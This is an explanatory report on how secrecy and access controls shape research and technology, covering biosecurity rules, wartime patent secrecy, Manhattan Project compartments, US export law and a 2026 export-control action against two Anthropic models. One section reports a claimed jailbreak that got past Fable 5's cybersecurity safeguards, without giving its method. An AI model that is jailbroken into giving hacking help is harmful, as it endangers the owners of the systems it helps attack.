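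Interviews help show where some of the money and time went. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, the study's senior researcher, says some scientists told her that paperwork doubled the time their work took and that they were spending research money on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, recalled waiting about a month for permission to enter a BSL-4 laboratory in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer waited six to nine months just to train at BSL-3. The Army has extra rules, so civilian laboratories may have been quicker.

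In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the controls. In earlier surveys, about 40% reported spending research funds on compulsory security upgrades. Such surveys mostly miss people who have already left the field.

The early growth did not last either. At the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people, including support staff, had approval to work with select agents at over 400 institutions. By the end of 2024, both numbers had fallen by more than 30%. Changes in funding and in the list of select agents could explain much of the fall, so it is weak evidence about how much the rules burden research.

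The benefit of the select agent rules is as hard to measure as their harm to research. Laboratories reported 727 losses and releases between 2004 and 2010 but no thefts, and nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. Even with the rules, a trained microbiologist can isolate many select agents from soil or sick animals.

### Patents sealed in the Second World War

From 1940 the US patent office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret, and it stopped processing the application while the order lasted. Gross (2022) studied the effects of these orders in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. The office issued about 11,200 of them during the Second World War, roughly one for every 25 applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. Inventors could not appeal, and could go to prison for two years for breaking an order. On 30 November 1945 the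 government lifted nearly all the remaining orders.

Officials tended to seal the important patents, and sealed patents eventually received more citations than similar open ones, so a simple comparison of the two would be misleading. Gross avoided this problem by using the mass release, which made patents public at the same time after different periods of secrecy. An application from 1940 could spend five years under seal, and one from early 1945 less than a year. He compared sealed patents with others in the same technology and filing year, then looked at whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. He measured follow-on invention mainly by whether later patents cited the original. Patent examiners added most of these citations, so a citation shows that a related invention appeared, whether or not its inventor had read the earlier patent.

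Among firms without wartime government research contracts, long secrecy reduced follow-on invention. Sealed patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than sealed patents from 1940, after adjusting for technology and year. The difference was largest among inventions filed three or four years after the original, then faded. Secrecy therefore seems to have reduced follow-up work for a few years, not permanently. Patents that officials had considered sealing but left open showed no such pattern, which makes it more likely that secrecy itself was responsible.

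There was no detectable effect among government contractors or in the sample as a whole. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. Sharing within a small approved group may have preserved much of the follow-up work, but contractors also had a government customer that wanted the work to continue.

Secrecy orders also changed what firms worked on. Firms with a larger share of their patents sealed were more likely to stop patenting in the affected technology, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government contracts reacted most. Gross thinks they probably cut research rather than keeping their inventions as trade secrets, because large firms would be more likely to switch to trade secrets. He also searched the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogues for new terms from chemical patents. Almost no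 terms from sealed patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference between sealed and open patents.

The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. New technical words from the titles of sealed patents did not become much more common in other patents and in books until 1945. However, we cannot tell from printed books what foreign spies learned. The effects on invention might have been worse if the secrecy had lasted longer than five years, or milder if it had begun in peacetime, when firms had more alternatives.

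### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves ran the wartime atomic bomb project and divided it into compartments. Workers learned only what their own jobs required, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. William J. Wilcox, Jr., a chemist at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recalled in a 2006 Nuclear Museum interview that staff could refer to uranium only by the codename "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment. Groves wrote in his memoirs that compartments were the heart of security.

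Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, insisted on weekly colloquia, arguing that the scientists could not solve the hardest problems unless they talked to one another. Groves reluctantly allowed the meetings. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, worked on the project in Chicago. He complained that the compartments had delayed the bomb because people who held different parts of an answer could not discuss them. This was his own judgement, and he and Groves disliked each other intensely.

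Szilard's claim can't be checked, because nobody can rerun the Manhattan Project without compartmentalization. The historian Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that scientists at Los Alamos designed and made the weapons essentially from scratch in less than three years, so secrecy can hardly have crippled the work. But Los Alamos was also unusually open internally, thanks to Oppenheimer's colloquia.

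*Los Alamos From Below*, a recollection the physicist Richard Feynman gave decades later, includes a vivid account of the harm. Oak Ridge was separating uranium-235, the explosive form, from ordinary uranium, and most of the workers did not know what the material was for. According to Feynman, the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw people wheeling around a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way. They did, and had no idea that this could be dangerous.

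The Army had worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and believed the plant would never have that much in one place. The Army did not know that water slows neutrons down, and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium. In water, a small fraction of that amount could start a chain reaction that could kill everyone nearby with radiation, though it would not destroy a city.

Feynman inspected the plant and found further risks, such as stacks of boxes on opposite sides of the same wall. An officer told him to give the staff safety instructions without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow the rules reliably unless they understood them, and a colonel thought for five minutes and let him explain. The engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

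He told this as an entertaining story with himself as the hero, so he may have embellished the details over time. The National Park Service confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. The Nuclear Museum reports 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries across the Manhattan Project between January 1943 and June 1945, about 62% below private industry. These figures don't contradict his story, because injury statistics don't count prevented accidents.

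Feynman also describes a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing why. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what the numbers meant, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman credits the explanation. But he had also just replaced a manager who was neglecting the work, and the group had learned to run several problems through the machines at once. The explanation may well have motivated them to find better methods, but it may not account for the whole gain.

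### Need-to-know before and after September 11

Secrecy can cause an intelligence agency to miss a warning. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes how this happened with two al-Qaeda members who were later on the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA followed them to a meeting in Malaysia. It learned that one had a US visa, and by March it knew that the other had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not ask for them to be put on a watchlist until August 2001. In June 2001, officials showed photographs from the meeting to FBI agents investigating an earlier al-Qaeda bombing, but did not tell the agents everything they knew about the people pictured. When the FBI began looking for the two men, an analyst kept those agents out of the search because the lead had come from intelligence.

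The 9/11 Commission found that agencies punished people for disclosing too much and rarely rewarded them for sharing. It recommended replacing the "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one. Someone who holds a file often cannot judge who else needs it, because they don't know what other people are working on. CIA officers, for example, could not easily have guessed which FBI agent would recognise a name.

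Need-to-know rules caused only part of the failure. Staff also misunderstood the legal limits on passing intelligence to criminal investigators, and some forgot to follow up. The 9/11 Commission knew in hindsight which clues mattered, while officials in 2001 had to find them among thousands of others. The Commission could not show that better sharing would have stopped the attacks.

Agencies then opened more of their files to one another. The State Department, for example, made many diplomatic cables available on a military network that a very large number of people with security clearances could use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them for the website WikiLeaks. The State Department cut its database off from the network later that year. Wider sharing had increased both the number of people who could leak a given file and the number of files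 each of them could leak.

### How restrictions slow research

Useful critics are often people nobody would have thought to put on an access list. Feynman recalls that Niels Bohr, by then one of the most famous physicists in the world, asked to see him before a meeting of senior Manhattan Project scientists because only Feynman was willing to tell him that an idea was bad. Feynman also recalls visiting the project's Chicago laboratory and solving in half an hour a problem that had occupied a group for three months. Both stories flatter him, but they illustrate a problem with need-to-know rules, since managers cannot always predict who will be able to help.

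Secrecy plausibly leads to duplicated work, but there is little evidence for this. Two teams in separate security compartments may solve the same problem without finding out, and outsiders cannot count such cases while both projects are secret. Some duplication is useful, because two teams that reach the same answer independently have checked each other's work.

Researchers may also switch to subjects with fewer restrictions. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select agents rather than meet the new legal requirements, and Morse reports that many others feared an accidental violation would damage their careers. Two biologists, Casadevall and Relman, suggested that curators had destroyed collections of microbes to avoid registering them. Morse replies that the government tried to find new homes for unwanted collections, and that nobody knows how many would have been lost anyway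 for lack of money.

Foreign colleagues are often the first to lose access. More than 20% of select agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said the rules affected their ability to collaborate at home or abroad. After a US soldier in Afghanistan died of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in 2009, a German institute studied the virus. Hensley told Grant that her laboratory had been trying for nine months to get a sample, and she partly blamed other countries' own strict laws.

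The publication data are less clear. Dias and colleagues found that American and foreign scientists wrote more Ebola papers together after 2002. Joint anthrax papers declined only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, the research that the select agent rules affect least. General caution about anthrax or new domestic funding might explain that decline better than the rules.

No study appears to compare safety or security research before and after a developer restricted access to an AI model. The evidence is mostly testimony, such as the security researchers' complaints in RUSI's commentary. Outside researchers who study model internals commonly use open-weight models because they cannot inspect closed ones, much like the biologist who switches to an easier organism. Their work can still be valuable, but a result from an open model may not hold for a more capable one that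 they could not test.

### What compartments save and what they lose

Compartments limit the damage one insider can do. If everyone in an institution can read all *k* of its files, one insider can expose all *k*. If the institution divides both the people and the files evenly into *c* compartments, an insider can expose only *k*/*c*. With 1,000 files and 10 compartments, the potential loss falls from 1,000 files to 100.

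The institution also loses connections between files in different compartments. A set of *k* files has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 1,000 files have 499,500. Ten compartments of 100 files contain 4,950 pairs each, or 49,500 in total. Nobody can see both files in the other 450,000 pairs, about 90% of the total. In general, with *c* equal compartments, somebody can still see both files in roughly 1/*c* of the pairs.

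Restricting access also means that fewer people read each file, so mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. If each reader has an independent 5% chance of noticing a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of 100 readers notices it is more than 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). With 10 readers, it is about 40%.

Splitting the files evenly into *c* compartments reduces both exposure and connections to about 1/*c*, so no intermediate number of compartments is ideal. Let *V* be the value of all the connections, *H* the harm if every file leaked, and *P* the chance that one insider betrays the institution. If value and harm are spread evenly across the files, the remaining connections are worth *V*/*c* and the expected harm is *PH*/*c*, leaving a net value of (*V* − *PH*)/*c*. The institution therefore does best with no compartments if *V* is greater than *PH*, and with as many as possible if *PH*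 is greater.

Compartments are worthwhile in practice because some files are more closely related than others. An analyst of submarines seldom needs a report on missile fuel, so separating the two subjects reduces what she could leak and does little to hinder her work. A manager who knows which files belong together can keep most of the valuable connections and still limit the damage from a leak. This is easier in a factory that follows a settled design than in research or intelligence, where the most valuable connection may be one that nobody expected. Even in a factory, the manager can withhold information that workers need, as the Army did when it kept neutron physics from Oak Ridge.

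An institution can recover some connections by letting a few people work across compartments, but each of them could then expose far more than *k*/*c*. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist at Los Alamos whose work took him across much of the design of the plutonium bomb, gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of it. David Greenglass, a machinist there who also spied for the Soviet Union, could provide only rough sketches and descriptions. Access was not the only difference between them, since Fuchs also knew more physics. A systems administrator such as Edward Snowden can cross compartments too, unless the institution restricts administrators separately.

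The arithmetic also works only if harm grows with the number of files. Compartments give much less protection when one file contains most of the danger, such as a complete weapon design or the weights of an AI model. Letting fewer people copy that file still lowers the chance of a leak, but an insider who reaches it can take nearly everything at once.

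## How does export licensing control knowledge as well as goods?

Most advanced technology belongs to private companies that want to sell it abroad, so the government generally can't classify it. Instead, it uses export licences to decide which foreigners may have it. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses most other sensitive items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Many of these items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The EAR also cover software and "technology", which here means the information needed to develop, make or use a product.

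### What, where, who and what for

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends mainly on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS's *Part 732*, a guide to using the regulations, also lists the recipient's other activities, because an exporter may be barred from supplying someone who finances or ships goods for a weapons project.

Suppose a company wants to sell a gravity meter, which measures tiny variations in gravity. Geologists use these meters to look for oil, and a navy can use them to navigate submarines. The meter is entry 6A007 on the Commerce Control List. The 6 stands for sensors and lasers, and the A for equipment. Software entries have a D instead, and technology entries an E. The entry lists national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism as reasons for control. The company then checks the Country Chart, a table of countries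 and reasons for control. If there is an X in the destination country's row under any of the meter's reasons, the company needs a licence, so it may need one to sell the meter to Brazil but not to Canada.

Items that fall under the EAR but have no entry on the list are called EAR99. Most ordinary goods are in this category, and companies can usually export them without a licence. They still can't send them to an embargoed country or a banned buyer, or supply them for a prohibited use, such as a chemical weapons programme.

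A licence exception lets an exporter proceed without applying for a licence if the transaction meets published conditions. One exception covers many encryption products, but BIS must first review how some of them work. Exceptions generally do not override embargoes or the bans on particular buyers and uses. If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS normally consults the Defense, State and Energy departments.

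Exporters usually classify their own products. They can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a ruling, but if they classify a product wrongly, they still need any licence it requires. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The government relies on penalties to make exporters classify carefully, whereas it approves every individual who handles a select agent.

### Banned buyers, visits and private letters

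The Entity List names foreign companies, universities and people that need a licence for some or all items, often including EAR99 goods. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. According to a BIS rule from December 2024, the committee adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

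US officials also carry out end-use checks, visiting a buyer before BIS approves a licence or after the goods arrive. If they cannot confirm that a buyer is genuine, BIS may put it on a separate Unverified List, which brings extra conditions. A visit works fairly well for a large machine, because an inspector can see whether it is in the factory named on the licence. It works badly for software, because an inspector who finds the licensed copy in the right place still cannot tell whether other copies exist.

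BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The duty begins when BIS informs the company that a transaction carries an unacceptable risk. The letter can be confidential and can cover items that would otherwise need no licence. BIS says that if goods are already on their way, the exporter must stop the shipment until it has a licence.

In August 2022 BIS used such letters to restrict Nvidia's and AMD's sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it published general rules that October. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter of this kind about two of its models.

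These letters let the government act within days, while a new list entry can take months to draft. But a company's competitors may not know about the requirement, and the public has no chance to comment on it. Nvidia's letter became public because the company had to warn its investors.

### How showing someone a file becomes an export

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons. BIS's *Deemed Exports* notes that many deemed export licences are for people doing scientific research.

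Most academic work falls outside the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because the regulations exclude published information, what universities teach in their listed courses, and the results of fundamental research. Research counts as fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish its results and have not accepted restrictions on it for commercial or national security reasons.

If a doctoral student at a US university holds a student visa and comes from a country for which the Country Chart requires a licence, she can still read a published paper about a new method for designing sensors without one. Published information is outside the EAR, even if it might be useful to a foreign army.

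Next, her supervisor shows her the source code, the human-readable instructions that a programmer writes, of a controlled sensor-design program that a company has lent to the laboratory. Showing her the code requires a licence unless an exception applies. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, an item is released when a foreign person inspects it in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or when somebody passes on the contents in speech or writing. The law treats this release as an export to her home country, even though the code never left the building. Her trustworthiness does not affect whether the university must apply for a licence.

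The exclusion for fundamental research would not help the supervisor, because it covers what comes out of the research and not the controlled material that goes into it, as BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* explains. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide for universities and companies that work together, gives the same warning about a company's proprietary information.

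Finally, the student runs the finished program on a laboratory computer. The program is in object code, the form that a computer executes and people can hardly read. She does not need a licence to use it there, because the definition of a deemed export excludes object code. If she flew home with the program on her laptop, though, taking it out of the country would be an ordinary export and could need a licence.

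Her thesis should also be outside the EAR if she is free to publish it. The company may check that she has not accidentally disclosed its secrets, or ask for a short delay to protect a patent. But if the laboratory decides to keep her results confidential, they can become subject to the EAR. An official question-and-answer guide in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applied the same test to sending a doctoral thesis abroad.

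The supervisor's duty begins when he reveals the code. If he had only left it on a shared drive that she could have opened but never did, that would probably not have been a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access does not reveal the technology. The select agent rules are much stricter, since a cleaner who could reach a pathogen counts as having access to it.

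In this example, whether information is controlled depends more on its form than on how dangerous it is. A clear published paper might teach the student more than thousands of lines of badly written code. But the exclusions give scientists a fairly predictable rule, and restricting a paper that anyone can download would achieve little.

### Encryption as a munition

In the early 1990s, the US government had strong encryption software on the same export control list as tanks and missiles. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Intelligence agencies worried that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their communications. An exporter needed a licence from the State Department, which rarely approved strong encryption for general sale.

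Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and it told him he did. He sued in 1995, arguing that programmers express ideas in source code, so requiring a licence to publish it violated the constitutional right to free speech. A federal judge agreed in 1996 that source code is speech. That year President Clinton moved most encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, but exporters still needed licences.

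In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. It found that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, and that applicants had no adequate way to challenge their decisions in court. But the court withdrew the ruling a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing could take place, and the case ended in 2003 without a final decision on whether the licensing scheme was constitutional.

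In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained source code, but that a disk with the same code was a munition. Because the rule allowed books, supporters of PGP, a popular program for encrypting email, printed its source code in books and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. PGP had spread abroad soon after its author, Phil Zimmermann, released it in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case.

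BIS's *Part 734* still places a printed book of encryption source code outside the EAR but an electronic copy within them. Even the exclusion for university teaching in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.9 Educational information* (2013) did not cover encryption software.

The controls also made ordinary products less secure. For several years, American companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers. The 128-bit keys in the domestic versions had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many to search. Many websites still supported weak "export-grade" encryption long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make browsers use it.

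By the late 1990s, online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were willing to sell it. In January 2000 the US government let companies export most commercial encryption after a technical review. People could also publish encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government, and since 2021 most have not needed to notify it.

### What the precedent says about AI models

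Opponents of licensing AI models think the encryption controls failed and that AI licensing would fail in the same way. Foreigners got strong encryption anyway, while American companies that followed the rules sold weaker products and Bernstein, then a student, had to sue to publish his work. Model weights are also easy to copy, and a developer could claim, as Bernstein did, that the government may not require a licence to publish them.

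Supporters of licensing can reply that the controls delayed the widespread use of strong encryption. Determined users could get PGP, but most people used whatever came with their computer, and for much of the 1990s the versions sold abroad had weak encryption. The government also chose to relax the rules, so the courts never settled whether it could have kept them.

Encryption and AI differ in ways that help the supporters. A competent programmer anywhere could write an encryption program from a few published pages, but training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power. Keeping the weights from foreigners could therefore delay them for longer, provided that nobody steals the file and foreign developers do not catch up. The free speech argument also seems weaker for weights, because a programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code but can learn very little from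 reading billions of numbers.

Encryption is a much better precedent for open weights. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a licence requirement mainly restricts those who choose to comply, as it did with PGP.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It added the weights of advanced closed models to the Commerce Control List for the first time, under a new entry, 4E091, in which the E stands for technology. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Running 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in about four months.

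This threshold was easy to check, but it measured only how much computing power went into training a model. Two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in how much information about viruses they can provide, and developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computing. The entry did not cover models whose weights anyone could download, so a developer would have needed a licence to send its closed weights to a laboratory in many countries but could have published the same weights online without one.

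The AI Diffusion Rule's restrictions on model weights had an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The restrictions also applied to some weights that foreign companies produced abroad with chips made using US technology. A larger part of the rule dealt with chips. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries: 18 close allies faced almost no limits, most other countries had caps on the number of chips, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could not buy advanced chips.

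Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its staff not to enforce it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries, and promised a replacement. But the text stayed in the regulations, so for the next 18 months companies had to rely on officials' promise not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out that BIS had not specifically addressed the entry for model weights.

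The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It deleted entry 4E091 and the restrictions on weights produced abroad, and did not replace them with a new entry for weights (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The new rule restricts the computing power needed to train and run models.

Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips without a licence, but they could rent time on them in other countries' data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800,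 so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that use the chips exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, can claim an exemption.

An exporter cannot avoid the rule by remaining ignorant, because BIS presumes that it knows about the forbidden use if a foreign data centre will not provide enough information about its customers. A data centre that already supplies customers for that use has 90 days to get a licence, and one that starts later also needs one, even if the chips left the United States long ago. BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

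BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant policy shift and notes that BIS had asked Congress to grant it this power. A company could therefore argue in court that BIS has exceeded its authority. The interim rule is open for comment until January 2027.

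Now that entry 4E091 is gone, unpublished weights appear to be classified as EAR99, like most ordinary goods. A developer still can't send them to a banned buyer or an embargoed country, and BIS can still restrict a particular model by writing to its developer.

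## What happened when the United States applied export controls to an AI model?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a private licensing letter to bar every foreign national from two of Anthropic's hosted models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Until then, export controls on AI had dealt almost entirely with chips. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the Commerce Department's action the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to a model.

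### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. The company had earlier warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held that model back from wide release. Fable 5, the public version, had extra cybersecurity safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters journalist Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release.

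At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreigners access without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order did not forbid Americans to use the two models it covered, but Anthropic could not reliably tell Americans from foreigners, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. It left its other models running.

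On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models.

### A claimed way round the safeguards

The dispute began with a jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way round Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials reluctantly turned to export controls after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

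Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It pointed out that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. In its view, no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so withdrawing a model whenever somebody found one would halt almost all new releases.

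More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Their opinion carries some weight because they can judge how serious a software flaw is, but neither side has published the demonstration, so outsiders cannot check who was right. Even if Anthropic's description is accurate, a jailbreak that found minor flaws in one test might find worse ones in another.

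Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. According to Freifeld, who saw a copy, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them from somebody else. He did not explain what those users could do with the models. The two reasons may be connected, since a foreign spy could use the jailbreak to get help with an attack. But an American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and the order did not apply to him.

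### Which rules did Commerce rely on?

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review calls it odd that Commerce used this provision against all foreign nationals. Commerce could point out that a Canadian customer might pass the model's help on to Chinese intelligence, but that reasoning would justify a licence requirement for almost any product and any foreign customer.

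The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether his department had first completed the interagency consultation and public notice that they believed the act required. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also asked for the facts behind the claimed military intelligence risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)).

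Even if both provisions applied, Commerce still had to show that using a hosted model involves an export. Rozenshtein separates three things that it might have been trying to control:

| What Commerce might control | Who would need a licence | Fit with export law | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who can reach them | Strong | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
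| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Arguable | Commerce named no particular answers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Weak | Using a program on somebody else's server has not usually counted as an export |

The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's own foreign employees, because showing someone the weights probably releases controlled technology, as showing them source code does. But the order also barred these employees from merely using the models. Rozenshtein notes that they included some of the researchers Anthropic might have needed to fix the problem.

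### Does answering a prompt release the model?

Suppose a Canadian lawyer in New York asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. This would be a deemed export only if Anthropic released controlled technology or source code to her. She receives a summary from Anthropic's servers but doesn't see the model's weights or code, so the Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release of the model.

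BIS does not count potential access as a release, which would weaken any argument by Commerce that the lawyer might extract something from the model later. If she were in Toronto, Commerce could try the ordinary definition of an export, which covers sending an item out of the country. It would then have to show that Anthropic had sent her the model, even though the model stayed on Anthropic's servers.

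The closest existing case is cloud computing, which BIS had long treated as a service outside the EAR. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. Its supporters apparently thought existing law did not reach that far. The bill had not become law as of November, according to WilmerHale.

The deemed export rule excludes object code, which also counts against the order. A foreign student who receives a controlled program as object code has a copy of it, and a skilled engineer could reverse engineer that copy into something like the source code. The rule still does not treat the copy as a release, so it is hard to see why the possibility of extraction should lead to the lawyer being treated as having received one when she has only a summary of her contract.

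Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers such as DeepSeek of doing this. Someone who distils a model never sees its weights but may gain much of its ability, which might matter more to a foreign army than the weights themselves. Commerce could also argue that BIS excluded object code by a specific rule and has never made such a rule for hosted models.

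Even so, distillation seems a poor reason to bar every foreign user. The lawyer's single request reveals almost nothing about how to rebuild the model. Distillation takes so many requests that a developer can look for unusual volumes and block the accounts responsible. An American company could also distil the model and sell the result.

### Could a single answer be controlled technology?

Rozenshtein suggests another theory that avoids the problem of release. The EAR control some equipment and software for cyberattacks, along with the information needed to develop or use them. If a model writes instructions for building such software, those instructions might be controlled technology. The user has plainly received the instructions, so the theory doesn't depend on whether she has received the model.

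This theory fits the government's worry about hacking far better than the claim that every conversation exports the model. But Commerce would have to say which controlled items the answers could help somebody build, and Lutnick named only the two models. A summary of a contract contains no controlled technology, and an answer that nobody has requested does not exist yet. Under this theory, Commerce could justify a total ban only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the harmless ones. That argument would depend on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

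Anthropic might also have claimed the EAR's exclusion for published software. According to the Harvard Law Review, this argument is plausible because the company had already made Fable 5 widely available. The argument is less convincing for the weights, which Anthropic never published.

The government had other laws, but they fitted no better. The Treasury already uses sanctions law to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But that law exempts "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers, and it gives the Treasury no direct equivalent of the private letter. Commerce could not simply adopt the Treasury's broader reading, because the two departments act under different statutes.

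### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued the US government in federal court in Washington. Legion is a US company that builds software for trial lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion said that it had lost its main development tool overnight and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion made these claims as a litigant, and it could still use Anthropic's older models.

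Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. It is unclear how much this argument would have helped, because the protection for such materials comes from sanctions law and Lutnick had relied on export law.

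Legion dropped the case in early July, within days of learning that the controls had been lifted (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge ruled on whether answering a prompt is an export. Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption controls ended in a similar way. If Commerce sends another letter of this kind, a developer will have to rely on commentators' opinions rather than a court decision.

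### Why Anthropic could not simply exclude foreigners

The deemed export rule is workable in a university laboratory, where supervisors know their doctoral students and the university has copies of their visas. Anthropic had no comparable knowledge of the people using Fable 5, which it described as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

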